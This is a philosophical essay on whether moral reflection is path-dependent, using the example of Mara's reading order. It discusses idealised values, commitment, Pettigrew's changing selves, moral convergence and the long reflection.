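Which values most routes lead to also depends on how one counts the routes. If the library in Mara's retreat holds nine books about poverty and one about the far future, most routes through it may begin with poverty. It would be strange if the librarian's purchases determined what is valuable for Mara. One could give some routes more weight than others, but that would bring back the problem of choosing an idealisation procedure.

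### A separate answer for each route

Another anti-realist might deny that anything is missing. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and nobody thinks a further fact decides whether she is really moving. Similarly, relieving poverty could be the most valuable thing for Mara relative to the route that begins with Singer, while protecting the long-run future could be the most valuable relative to the route that begins with Parfit. Each statement is definitely true or false, and the two older Maras don't contradict each other if each means "relative to my route".

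If value is relative to a route, the two Maras no longer seem to disagree. Yet when one tells the other that possible people matter, she means to deny something the other believes, not to describe the consequences of her own reading. The view also gives little help to a Mara who is still reflecting, because she hasn't finished any route. If she has 20 choices between two books ahead of her, more than a million routes are open to her, and she can't find out what is valuable relative to hers until she has chosen. When she asks which book to read next, the answer depends on the route, and each route may lead to values that favour taking it, as with Carlsmith's novel that turns readers into egoists.

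### Making a value by commitment

All these answers treat Mara's values as something for her to find out. Carlsmith calls this a passive approach to ethics, and thinks that an anti-realist who takes it too far will get stuck. Suppose that what is good is whatever Mara would believe to be good if she had full information. Once she has it, she asks whether pleasure is good. By her theory, the answer is whatever she believes. But to find out what she believes, she has to ask herself the same question again. She can escape this circle only by making up her mind. Carlsmith notes that a theory based on desires may avoid the circle, because desires can arise without anyone deciding to have them.

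On an active approach, people partly create their values by choosing. Carlsmith, quoted in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, writes that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now". The choices of Mara's idealised selves are then advice, which she may take or refuse even if all her routes converge. Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self and whatever in him led to it. Convergence therefore matters less on the active approach than it does to an idealising subjectivist, who would have to accept the result.

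Carlsmith borrows the distinction between active and passive from the philosopher Ruth Chang, though he says his own version may differ from hers. Chang's view starts from choices in which neither option seems better. Suppose Mara has offers from a malaria charity and from an institute that studies the long-run future, and after much thought she can't rank them. If the offers were exactly equally good, a slightly higher salary at the charity would make that offer better. But the extra money doesn't seem to, so they can't be equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

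When options are on a par, Mara's reasons don't settle the choice. Chang holds that she can then commit to one of them, which gives her a new reason to pursue it. Something similar seems to happen in love. Before two people commit to each other, each might have been as happy with somebody else. Afterwards, each has reasons to care for this partner in particular, and it would be odd to keep comparing the partner with strangers who have the same merits. In the same way, once Mara has committed to malaria work, she has more reason to attend to the lives it saves than she had when she was comparing the two offers.

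### Under-defined values

Gloor also thinks that people partly create their values, but he doesn't think that everyone must. He says that a person has under-defined values if all the facts about her beliefs and psychology don't pick out a unique set of values as hers. This can happen because no view stands out when she finishes reflecting or, as in Mara's case, because small changes in how she reflects would leave her confident of quite different views.

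He expects many people's values to be under-defined in population ethics, the subject on which her two selves disagree. When the population is fixed, giving people what they want is a fairly good guide to doing good for others. But when one is deciding whether to create people, the number and identity of those people are not yet settled. Some possible people would be very grateful to exist, and others would be happy but would not have minded never being born. The principle of giving people what they want no longer determines whose wishes to satisfy.

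Gloor thinks that under-defined values are a problem only for someone who would have reflected differently if she had known what she was assuming. His example is a person who avoids forming firm views on anything that equally thoughtful people dispute, because she believes in moral realism. She distrusts her own intuitions and waits for reflection to reveal the truth. If she learns that there is probably no such truth, and that waiting may leave her with no definite values, she may wish she had started forming her own views earlier.

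Someone else might know all this and carry on as before. She may care mainly about finding the moral truth if there is one, and accept an indefinite result if there isn't. Or she may not mind what happens in the disputed parts of ethics. Gloor sees nothing wrong with either attitude. He adds that a person may refuse, as a matter of deep principle, to form convictions where experts disagree, and that changing her mind about realism then need not affect her.

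This seems the right test for a view on which Mara's values can't be wrong by any standard outside herself. It also explains why the two bad trades matter. If she didn't realise that her indecision would lose her happiness for nothing in return, and would have settled on an exchange rate if she had, then her under-defined values are a problem by Gloor's standard.

But Gloor's test is based on what Mara would do if she knew more, and that may itself depend on her route. Suppose she learns that her values are under-defined just after reading a book in praise of decisiveness, and resolves to form convictions at once. Had she learned it after reading a book in praise of open-mindedness, it would not have bothered her. Whether her under-defined values are a problem for her would then be under-defined too. Gloor could accept this for borderline cases, but his test can't determine whether people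 like Mara should worry.

### Is a commitment without reasons arbitrary?

The obvious objection to making values by commitment is that if nothing favours one endpoint over another, Mara might as well toss a coin, and it is hard to see how anyone could devote her life to the result. In a dialogue near the end of his essay, Gloor has a critic ask why an anti-realist who finds several moral views defensible would not stay indifferent between them.

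He answers with a comparison to athletic fitness. Suppose someone grows up wanting to be as fit as possible, then learns that the ideal body for a marathon differs from the ideal body for a 100-metre sprint. No fact about fitness makes one of these the true ideal. She may not mind, or she may find that she loves long-distance running, and then it would be strange to tell her to stop training because sprinters are fit too. Mara's concern for the poor likewise began with concern for a drowning child, which never depended on expecting every thoughtful person to agree with her. Learning that they wouldn't all agree removes evidence that she has found a moral truth, but the child still matters to her as much as before.

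This is a good answer for people who already have a conviction. Gloor says that once people see their options clearly, they either find that they have strong opinions or they don't, and it no longer feels like a choice. But people with strong opinions have reasons for choosing as they do, because they are acting on what they already care about. The objection concerns someone who sees all the options and isn't drawn to any of them, and Gloor grants that picking one would feel arbitrary to that person.

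Chang's account has more to offer Mara. When two options are on a par, there are good reasons for each, so choosing one is different from choosing for no reason. Mara just lacks a reason that settles the matter. People don't feel indifferent about such choices, so Carlsmith also distinguishes them from picking one of two identical tins in a shop. He admits he hasn't worked out how a choice can create a standard without being arbitrary.

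If commitments can create reasons, we need to explain why Mara couldn't make eating bricks worthwhile by committing herself to it. Chang can explain this, because she thinks that commitment works only where a person's other reasons don't settle the choice, and Mara has excellent reasons not to eat bricks. An anti-realist needs some other source for these limits, which could be the agreement among Mara's endpoints. All three reject torture, so no commitment could make torture valuable for her, but she could commit herself to valuing knowledge at anywhere between half a unit of happiness and three units. Carlsmith would probably find this too strict, since he lets a person reject even what all her idealised selves agree on.

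Another worry is that Mara could undo her commitment the next morning. In the comments on Gloor's essay, Wei Dai asks what would stop him from abandoning a conviction when he heard a persuasive argument against it. The only way he can think of is to block such arguments from his mind, which he considers dangerous. Gloor replies that a conviction is something much weaker, a view that a person is very confident she won't give up, though occasionally she will turn out to be wrong about this. A commitment can therefore give Mara a reason to stay with malaria work when she is merely bored or tempted, while still letting her change her mind in response to a good argument.

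The outcome still depends on the route. Mara will probably commit herself to the poor if she reads Singer first and to the future if she reads Parfit first, so a defender of commitment has to accept that there was no fact about which she should choose before she chose. Afterwards there is such a fact, and it depends partly on what she did. This will disappoint someone who hoped to discover what to value through reflection, because she has to decide at the point where her routes divide.

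## Should you care about outcomes in which you came to value something else?

Suppose Mara will end up with values X if she reads Singer first and values Y if she reads Parfit first. Before she opens either book, she can ask how much it matters that each of these possible future selves gets what she wants. In the X-world her life's work relieves present poverty, and in the Y-world it protects the long-run future. The X-world scores 10 by X and 2 by Y, and the Y-world scores the reverse. She could also aim for a compromise that scores 7 by both, such as clinics in poor countries that treat the sick and give early warning of new pandemics.

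If she split her working life evenly between the two causes, and every hour did as much good as the last, the result would score 6 by either standard (half of 10 plus half of 2). The clinics score 7 because the same hours serve both causes.

Mara could judge these outcomes by any of three rules:

- The insider rule judges each outcome by the values she would hold in it.
- The fixed-standard rule picks one endpoint and judges every outcome by that.
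- The averaging rule scores each outcome by every endpoint and takes the average.

| Rule | X-world | Y-world | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Fixed standard, using X | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Fixed standard, using Y | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Averaging | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Under the insider rule, both pure worlds beat the compromise by 10 to 7 and tie with each other. Mara may as well start with either book, because she will approve of the result. If she uses X as a fixed standard, she prefers the X-world to the compromise and the compromise to the Y-world. She also has a reason to read Singer first, because she would work for the Y-world if she came to hold Y. If she uses Y, she has the same reason to start with Parfit. Only the averaging rule recommends the clinics.

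The averaging rule can weight the endpoints unequally. If X has weight *w* and Y has the rest, the X-world scores 2 + 8*w*, which is more than the clinics' 7 only when *w* is above 5/8. So the clinics remain the best choice unless one endpoint has more than 5/8 of the weight.

The insider rule favours the pure worlds only because Mara's values come to match her choice. Suppose she signs a binding contract to work on poverty for life, but her later reading is as likely to leave her with Y as with X. The X-world is then equally likely to score 10 or 2, an average of 6, so the insider rule favours the clinics too.

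In practice, people's values often follow their choices. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values because it gives her some freedom to direct her own work. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs, so if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more. Police work will then suit her very slightly better than conservation would suit her now. Under the insider rule she should therefore join the police, but if her present values are the fixed standard, she should choose conservation.

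### What the insider rule would approve of

Changing a person is often easier than changing the world. Suppose a drug would make Mara care about nothing except dusting her shelves. A life of dusting scores 0 by both X and Y, but 10 by the values she would have after taking the drug. The insider rule therefore ranks that life equal to the X-world and above the clinics. By the same rule, a dictator who couldn't improve his subjects' lives would be right to brainwash them into loving the lives they had.

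To avoid this, the rule must count Mara's later values only if she reached them in an acceptable way. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor lists ways even well-equipped reflection could go wrong. Attackers might simulate a person's reflection to find out how to influence where it ends. Some arguments might persuade people by exploiting quirks of the human mind. He imagines a sweet so delicious that many people would give up everything else they value to eat more of it. They might feel they had discovered a morality centred on sweets, but an onlooker would suspect that something had gone wrong. In the comments, he says someone with a firm view can stay open to changing it through a process she endorses.

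After taking the drug, Mara will be glad she took it, so her endorsement counts only if she gives it beforehand, while she still has her old values and understands how the process works. The drug and the sweet fail this test, but reading both authors passes. With this restriction, though, her present attitudes determine which later values count, so the rule no longer leaves everything to the person she becomes.

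The restriction is in effect a requirement of autonomy, or governing one's own life. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) observes that philosophers have discussed at length what changing values mean for rational choice but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

Another of Pettigrew's cases shows that the restriction may not be enough. Deborah wants a baby, but she has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would prefer having that child to having any other. By the values she would hold in each outcome, she does equally well either way. Almost everyone would still tell her to wait, even though nobody has manipulated her and she would endorse in advance the process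 by which parents come to love their children.

A defender of the insider rule can answer that loving someone differs from judging that an outcome is better. Deborah could love her child above all others and still think, on reflection, that a woman in her earlier position ought to wait. This is a good reply, but it limits the rule to a person's reflective judgements and excludes many attachments by which people judge their lives.

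The insider rule also favours outcomes in which you are easier to please. Pettigrew's Cheragh has spent five years planning a novel that would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise her standards so that the novel no longer met them. Suppose that by her present standards, writing the novel scores 8 and not writing it scores 4, while by the higher standards the scores are 3 and 5. Whichever she chooses, she will wish she had chosen otherwise. The insider rule compares the 3 she would give her life if she wrote the novel with the 4 she would give it if she didn't, so it favours not writing. Averaging over both standards favours writing, by 5.5 to 4.5.

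Mara faces a similar problem if Y is the more demanding set of values. Under the insider rule, she should then avoid Parfit because his arguments would make her harder to satisfy. Someone who wants to know what is worth doing could hardly accept that reason.

### Tastes, ideals and lost ambitions

The insider rule works best for desires that a person wants to satisfy only if she still has them, which Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If you want to swim this evening, you probably want to do so only if you still feel like it then. In an example from Pettigrew, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip now, but he will probably hate it then, so he should keep his money.

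Ideals are different, because people want to live up to them even if they stop caring about them. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Pettigrew's Fernando faces a milder version of this choice. He can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to effective charities, though he knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

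Both men judge the future by their present ideals, which is the fixed-standard rule. But the older Fernando could hold his wish to provide for his children as deeply as the younger man holds his belief in charity, and think it equally binding. The rule must therefore specify whose ideals to use, and the fact that one set came first is a poor reason to choose it.

Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to be a musician because she placed enormous value on the emotional side of life. She has lost that ambition completely and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, a band and a university each offer her a place. Few people would tell her to join the band for the sake of her younger self. Parfit used a similar case, about a man who once wanted to be a poet, to challenge the view that a person should give equal weight to all her desires, past, present or future. If Blandine may ignore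 her younger self, then it seems the older nobleman may ignore his.

One reply is that the nobleman's younger self took precautions and Blandine's didn't. Another is that peasants are counting on the land, while nobody needs Blandine to play in a band. The second reply is better because it gives a reason to honour the old ideal that doesn't depend on how old the ideal is. It also shifts the question from whose values count to what is at stake for other people, which is where Mara's difficulty began.

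### Choosing a life before you can judge it

The rules all require the scores in the table, which Mara may be unable to supply. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and change what they care about most. Having a child is her best-known example. Someone who has never been a parent can't know what it would be like for her, so she can't assign it a value to compare with the value of remaining childless. Paul suggests that she decide instead whether she wants to discover who she would become.

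Mara could try to fill the gap by watching other people. Pettigrew, who spent over a decade wondering whether to adopt a child, noticed that some friends came to value time with a new child above time with their friends. Evidence like this might give Mara a rough probability for each set of later values, which she could use in her calculations like any other probability. Paul worries that someone who chooses how to live based on statistics about others is no longer choosing from her own point of view.

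This worry is more serious for parenthood than for Mara's reading. She mainly wants to know what she ought to do for others, rather than what her life will feel like, and she can learn a great deal about that duty from books before she commits herself. But she can't know in advance how it will feel to find one of the two causes overwhelmingly important, and that may decide between them.

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people usually come to hold a value gradually, rather than choosing between complete sets of values all at once. For example, someone enrols in a music class because she suspects there is more in a symphony than she can hear. She knows that her present reason for attending is a poor one and expects the class to give her a better one. On Callard's account, she looks up to the listener she is trying to become and judges herself by that listener's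 standard.

Pettigrew has a similar case. Giang values seriousness in everything and can't understand how anyone values frivolity. Yet he doesn't want to be quite like that, and he knows that spending more time with his friend Gail would gradually move his preferences towards hers. If he used a fixed standard that included only his present love of seriousness, he would conclude that he should avoid her. But that standard leaves out his wish to change, which is also a present attitude.

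Callard's account of aspiration explains how someone can rationally pursue a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. It gives Mara a reason to defer to one later self over another if she already suspects that Parfit has seen something she has missed. But she may suspect the same of Singer, and the account doesn't help someone choose between two such values when she is equally drawn to both.

### Averaging over selves

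In a blog post, Pettigrew treats himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. When he decides whether to adopt a child, he thinks he should act on a weighted average of their values, not just the values he has at the time. A committee might combine its members' opinions in a similar way.

He prefers this to three other solutions. The first is that a person's basic values never really change. Erik, for example, might say that he has always valued enjoyment and that only the means to it have changed. The second relies on a person's views about which values it would be good to have. The third is that there is one correct set of values, which everybody should use.

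Averaging can still favour a pure world if it includes only the selves a person would actually have. Suppose that the present, undecided Mara gives each pure world 6 and the compromise 7, and that her present and later selves have equal weight. If she brings about the X-world by becoming someone who holds X, she rates it 6 now and 10 later, for an average of 8. The compromise averages 7. The Mara who would have held Y never exists in that outcome, so her rating of 2 for the X-world is not counted. The averaging rule in the table counts both possible later selves, so it favours the compromise.

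There is a case for excluding the Mara who never exists, since no one is left disappointed. The case for including her is that the present Mara doesn't yet hold X or Y. If she lets the values she is about to acquire decide which values she should acquire, she is using the insider rule again and faces the same problems.

Averaging also requires a common scale, on which a 10 by the standard of X means as much as a 10 by the standard of Y. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether different selves' values can be compared like this. One method he considers, the Zero-One Rule, sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Under this rule, Mara's compromise outcome averages 0.625, and each of the two pure worlds averages 0.5.

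Now suppose we add a fourth outcome, which nobody has proposed, in which humanity dies out in a thousand years. It scores 2 by X, which is mainly about people alive now, and −90 by Y. On the new scale, Y's scores for the original three outcomes are all near the top, at 0.92 for the X-world, 0.97 for the compromise and 1 for the Y-world. The averages become 0.96 for the X-world, 0.80 for the compromise and 0.50 for the Y-world. The X-world now wins, although the original scores for those three outcomes haven't changed by either X or Y. If Mara averages, she needs a better way to compare X with Y, and it is hard to see where she could find one that favours neither.

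### Tying value to actual attitudes

Some subjectivists build a fixed standard into the meaning of "good". On a simple version of subjectivism, something is good if people approve of it, so cruelty would become good if a drug made everybody approve of it. On rigidified subjectivism, "good" refers to what people approve of as they actually are, so cruelty would still be bad even if everybody took the drug.

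This deals with brainwashing, but the people who took the drug could tie the word to their own attitudes in the same way and call kindness bad just as consistently. The philosopher David Lewis considered this approach in 1989 and thought it made the worry harder to express but didn't remove it. Someone who fears that her values are an accident will get little comfort from learning that her word for value refers to whatever she happened to end up valuing.

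Mara has a further difficulty, because her actual endpoint depends on what she does next. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned early draft, raises this problem for a version of the view on which morality is whatever people would in fact converge on. If people can influence what they converge on, they can make an action right by doing it, and could have made the opposite action right by doing that instead. The draft calls this result weird and the view very implausible.

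If Mara read Singer first, X would be her actual endpoint, and she could then truly say that the X-world was better all along. If she read Parfit first, she could say the same of the Y-world. Each Mara would condemn the other's outcome, which she would not do under the insider rule. But before she chooses, tying value to her actual endpoint guides her no better than the insider rule did. She could tie value to her present attitudes instead, but those settle little about the value of possible people.

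### Should worlds without convergence count for less?

Mara doesn't know whether her routes diverge. According to the forum post that defends the convergent morality thesis, she should base her decisions mainly on the possibility that reflection converges. If it doesn't, other people will eventually want things far from what she would want on reflection, so a future she helped to save would probably be far from ideal by her standard. The writer adds that what you would eventually want if you began reflecting tomorrow may not be very close to what you would want if you began today. In that case, your later values are almost as distant as a stranger's, and you have little reason now to prefer a flawed world that suits your later self to one that suits some other reasonable person.

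The size of this discount depends on how good a future without convergence would be by Mara's standard, as a share of the best she could hope for. Call that share the match, *m*, and let it be 1 if reflection converges. The writer's figures for whether human beings would agree give 60 per cent to some form of convergence and 40 per cent to none. The worlds without convergence then carry this fraction of the expected stakes:

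0.4*m* / (0.6 + 0.4*m*).

If the match is 0.1, they carry about 6 per cent and Mara can nearly ignore them, but if it is 0.6, they carry about 29 per cent. The argument therefore depends mostly on the match, which nobody has estimated.

A commenter on the post gave several reasons to expect a better match. It would be strange if people's endpoints had nothing to do with their present views, culture and background. The routes to Mara's endpoints also all start from the same values. People may also remain partly selfish, or partial to those close to them, which would make one person's endpoints more like each other than like a stranger's.

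The commenter also pointed out that people with different values can compromise, and that people who share Mara's values may gain control of most of the future. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a possible compromise that gives two groups nearly everything they want. The larger group wants a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia and gets the Milky Way, which is more than enough for that. The smaller group wants as much well-being as possible and gets all the other galaxies that people can reach.

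They are less hopeful when both sides always want more resources and have very particular uses for them. Two people who care above all about worship, but worship different gods, have little to offer each other, because no single act honours both. Either could make a better bargain with someone who cares about the environment. Threats could make things worse. A person who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless someone who does care hands over resources. If people carried out many such threats, the match could fall below 0.1 or even below zero.

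Mara's two endpoints may be more like the worshippers than like the groups that divide up the galaxies, because both endpoints are about helping people but differ on which people to help. Some work, such as the clinics, serves both endpoints, but a match of 0.6 would require such opportunities to be common.

The discount argument also seems to assume a fixed standard, since it measures the future against what Mara would eventually want if she began reflecting today. If she would instead come to share whatever values shaped the world she ended up in, the match under the insider rule would be 1, and worlds without convergence would count for their full 40 per cent. The writer remarks that one has no reason to prefer one's later self to a reasonable stranger, which suggests a kind of averaging that would put the match between the fixed-standard figure and 1.

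Some outcomes without convergence still matter even when the match is poor. Suppose the best future scores 10, an ordinary future without convergence scores 1, and a future full of torture scores −10 by the values at every endpoint. Preventing the torture is worth 20 points if reflection converges and the best future follows, and 11 points if it doesn't. Worlds without convergence then carry about 27 per cent of the expected stakes in preventing torture, despite a match of only 0.1. A heavy discount therefore makes sense for efforts to reach the best future, but much less sense for efforts to avoid the worst.

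The commenter's last objection was that convergence is a matter of logical risk. When Mara tosses a fair coin, either result is possible. But a complete description of her mind and of every argument she might meet may logically settle whether her reflection converges. One of the two possibilities would then be like a wrong answer to a long sum, and decision theorists disagree about how to treat such possibilities. The writer called this a great point, but it doesn't show that Mara should ignore her uncertainty. People can sensibly bet on a sum they haven't finished, and part of her uncertainty is ordinary ignorance of what human minds are like. In reply to the other objections, the writer conceded that the outcomes without convergence probably look quite different from the post's description, and admitted to not exploring that possibility properly because they didn't really believe in it.

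### How much one person can change

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a newer version of the argument, based on what a person can achieve. In their illustrative example, almost nobody would come to share your values, and you hold a billionth of all power. The future will then achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all the power. If you spent your life seeking power and multiplied your share by a hundred, you would raise that fraction to about a millionth.

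If a large share of humans, aliens and AI systems would converge, the future might have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and achieve 10 per cent of its potential if it does. Raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand would also be worth a millionth of the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a dedicated person can do better than that, so she should act mainly on the assumption of broad convergence.

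*Should we expect moral convergence?* explains why someone might draw a different lesson from low odds of convergence. If the chance of convergence were one in a billion, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would raise the chance of the best outcome by only one in a hundred billion. It might then be better to spread a particular set of values, or to build up resources for a long time and use them to steer the future. The two arguments differ on how far anyone could steer the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures, though only illustrative, are more relevant to Mara, who has about as much power as anybody else.

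Another reason, which they call much more debatable, is that a person may care more about what happens if there is convergence. MacAskill thinks he is much more likely to have strong preferences about the universe as a whole if there is convergence. Without it, he expects his reflective preferences to stay closer to present common sense. If he is right about himself, the discount reflects what he would value in each case, and people with other values need not share it.

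### A conviction that others would not share

Some people would have another reason to discount worlds without convergence, because they suspect that nothing really matters unless moral realism is true. The unsigned draft considers that someone might think the same moral theory matters thousands or millions of times more if realism is true, and so act as though it were. Its author has some sympathy with the idea but expects few people to find it appealing.

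Gloor argues against it in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, at least for the kind of realism under which all ideal reasoners would come to agree. He compares moral views to mountains. Someone with a clear view of the landscape would see a single mountain if realism is true and several if it is false, in which case different people may reasonably climb different ones. What draws a person to her mountain is the same either way, just as Mara's concern for a drowning child never depended on everyone sharing it.

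Whether someone should act as though there is a single moral truth depends on whether she already has a settled conviction. If she sees several reasonable sets of values and could only choose among them arbitrarily, she loses nothing by reflecting further in case there is a single right answer she has missed. If she has a settled conviction, she would have to give it up to return to open-ended reflection, and Gloor thinks this loss would be just as bad as missing the moral truth if there is one. He accepts that she should still give moral realism weight in proportion to how likely she thinks it is.

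Gloor's argument answers the view that a conviction matters less when people don't agree on it, but it doesn't answer the forum post. The post's discount is based on a prediction that a future in which people diverge will contain less of what Mara wants. Mara can accept that prediction and still want those things as much as ever.

The answer also depends on when Mara asks the question. Before she has read either author, she has no conviction yet, and averaging over her endpoints is a reasonable way to avoid favouring one by accident. If she later comes to hold X with conviction, she can judge outcomes by X and score the Y-world at 2. That doesn't entitle her to cheat or sabotage people who work for the Y-world. Gloor compares people with different moral convictions to members of rival political parties, who can oppose each other's aims and still respect the democratic process.

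## How should one reflect if the route may matter?

Before Mara can act on a conviction, she has to decide how to form one. Gloor's retreat with an AI advisor is an environment for reflection, and two people could use it very differently. One might arrive sure that relieving suffering comes first and ask the advisor only about details. Another might spend decades listening to every school of philosophy before favouring one.

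In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor calls a strategy conservative if a person guards the views she already holds, and open-minded if she tries to learn as much as she can without favouring any view. Most people fall in between, and a person can be conservative about one question and open-minded about another. Mara, for example, might be certain that she wants to help others but undecided about whether possible people count.

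Anyone who wants to finish reflecting has to start settling on views at some point. If moral realism is true, the time to start is when they know enough to see the right answer. Gloor thinks there is probably no such answer, and that no single time is right for everybody.

His main argument is that setting up open-minded reflection already takes judgement. Mara has to decide who may join her, which experiments to run, whether to enhance her own mind and when to stop. If she is competent to make these decisions before reflecting, it is hard to see why she isn't also competent to form some moral convictions. She may even be better placed to form convictions than to set up the reflection, because she has known since childhood what it is like to see someone suffer but has never designed a series of virtual lives.

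The argument shows that waiting is not a neutral choice, but not that early convictions are as safe as early decisions about how to reflect. If Mara picks a poor reading list, she can read more later, whereas a conviction in Gloor's sense is a view she protects from change. Gloor grants that human fallibility counts against both strategies, since people can't fully trust their present views or expect to reflect without making mistakes.

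So his advice depends on the person's reasons for waiting or settling early. You have a good reason to put off convictions if you have tried to form a view and are still unsure, or if you suspect your picture of the options is badly incomplete. Differences between your intuitions and other people's are a bad reason to wait, and so is the hope that the feeling of arbitrariness will go away by itself. You have a good reason to settle early if you can explain rival views as well as their defenders can and are still convinced, or if a view matters too much to you to risk drifting away from it. By these standards Mara, who has read neither author, should begin with an open mind about possible people.

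### Pitfalls inside the retreat

Gloor also worries about influences other than order. Even an advisor that tries to be neutral has to choose its words. If it speaks of "future generations" on one route and "hypothetical people" on another, Mara may respond differently to the same argument.

She may also get lonely or bored, and settle on values just to be done with it. Company would help, but then she might take on the values of people she loves or wants to impress. She might also get trapped in experiences, for example by asking to compare different kinds of pleasure and then spending centuries in the simulations and forgetting why she asked.

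Comfort and safety also affect how Mara reflects. The outside world is paused while she does so, so there is no emergency to respond to. Gloor suspects that ethics would then feel less like a mission and more like a novel she had always wanted to write. She also has nobody to compete with. That could make her thinking more honest, but competition may keep people from adopting values they couldn't live by in ordinary circumstances.

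### Comparing several routes

In Gloor's retreat, Mara could send copies of her younger self along different routes. This is the most direct safeguard against ending up with values that depend on the order in which she happened to consider things, because she can't tell from a single route whether another would have ended elsewhere.

A few copies may not be enough. Suppose 5 per cent of routes lead to importantly different values. If she runs ten copies on randomly chosen routes, there is a 60 per cent chance that none takes one of those routes. She would need 59 copies for a 95 per cent chance that at least one does. More copies won't reveal the effect of an influence they all share, such as an advisor with a slight bias, so she should vary the advisor and the company as well as the books. Gloor adds that the copies may not want to cooperate.

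If the copies disagree, Mara can have them study each other's reasoning, which would remove differences that came from one copy missing something. If they still disagree, she can hand authority to a copy she trusts, but her trust may depend on what she has read, including which copy's report she read first. She could give the reports to several more copies in different orders, but she would only learn whether the order matters.

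Without copies of herself to compare, Mara could look for people who started with views like hers and met the arguments in a different order. She could also write down what she thinks of each argument before discussing it, so she can notice later if she gives it more or less weight. Both methods are much weaker than comparing copies, partly because the other people will differ from her in more than their reading.

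### Small steps that each self approves

The idea of small improvements that each self approves comes from a commenter on Carlsmith's *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, who called them "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". The commenter is probably the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Carlsmith's answer mentions a 2012 post where the commenter sketched such a process, and Christiano (2012) tried to specify precisely a goal that an AI system could pursue without obviously terrible results in *A formalization of indirect normativity*.

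The first steps might be to give Mara enough sleep, free her from money worries and let her finish the books she has started. Few people would object to any of these, and they would probably make her better at choosing the next step.

The method guards against a sudden change of values, but not against a long series of small ones. Suppose Mara gives her sister's life as much weight as the lives of 100 strangers. She knows that she is rather partial, so she is willing to become a version of herself who gives her sister 10 per cent less weight. The new Mara feels the same about her remaining partiality and approves another 10 per cent cut. After 44 steps, her sister counts for slightly less than one stranger. The last Mara would let her sister drown to save a stranger who was any easier to reach, which would horrify the first Mara.

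Each Mara compares the next step only with her own position, so nobody along the way considers the total distance. One remedy is to give the first Mara a veto over the whole route, but people have made moral progress that their earlier selves would have rejected. Someone who grew up approving of slavery might come to oppose it through many small steps, and a veto by his earlier self would have prevented that. A better rule might let the first Mara see the whole route and hear the reasons for each step before deciding, though the order in which she hears them could still affect her decision.

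Early steps can also tip the balance between conflicting desires. The commenter points out that a person isn't a single coherent entity, and that different ways of improving her could favour different sides of her. If the first step is to relieve Mara's guilt, she may think more clearly, but guilt may have been what made Singer's argument matter to her. The commenter says the simple version of the method quickly loses its value once the most obviously broken and urgent things are fixed, because the hard questions about which improvements are best remain.

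Carlsmith describes how his trust would fade over such a series. He sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that has unlimited patience and can go anywhere in space and time, but is hardly any smarter than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines that the ghost can copy itself, and that the copies can alter their minds and build a civilisation, with crowds of them watching over any that try something risky. At first he would still defer to them. As they become harder for him to understand, he loses confidence in their values, and eventually he can no longer say whether they have gone wrong. Following them would then be his own choice, and he doesn't think he could discover whether it was correct.

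### Delaying what can't be undone

Mara can also avoid irreversible decisions. Instead of signing a contract to work on poverty for life, she could take a two-year job and keep reading. Waiting limits the damage if her initial view turns out to result from what she happened to read first.

Waiting leaves her less time to work. Suppose she has 40 working years, and a full career scores 10 if it matches the values she ends up with and 2 if it doesn't. If she commits now with an even chance of being right, her expected score is 6. If she spends five years finding out and does nothing useful meanwhile, she has 35 years left and scores 8.75. Waiting is better than committing now if it takes less than 16 years.

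This assumes that she would end up with the same values whatever she did. If her routes diverge, what she reads during those five years helps determine the values she will later use to judge the delay. She may be glad she waited, but she hasn't found out which career was right for her all along. Delay therefore helps most against ignorance and haste, and much less against path dependence.

Some of the irreversible changes are to Mara herself. She can leave a job, but she can't become someone who has never had a child or never heard a particular argument. If she postponed every experience that might permanently change her outlook, she would hardly be reflecting at all. A more workable rule is to start with the steps she can most easily reverse, such as visiting the refugee camp for a month before she agrees to spend ten years there.

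Some philosophers have proposed a delay for humanity as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that once humanity is safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, it should enter a "long reflection". People would take as long as they needed to work out what kind of future to aim for before doing anything that would settle it permanently. William MacAskill has defended a similar idea. Such a delay is appealing if moral views are still as immature as he and Moorhouse argue, because without it whoever is powerful at the time would decide for good.

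The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection is a very bad idea, because only an extremely strong world government could prevent lasting change for so long. Path dependence makes his objection more serious. Whoever ran the government would influence which views people heard, who could set up rival communities and when the reflection ended, so all of humanity might follow a single route. A looser arrangement, in which many societies experimented separately and agreed only to avoid a short list of permanent steps, would preserve more routes. But it would be harder to enforce, and one society that broke the agreement could decide the outcome for everyone.

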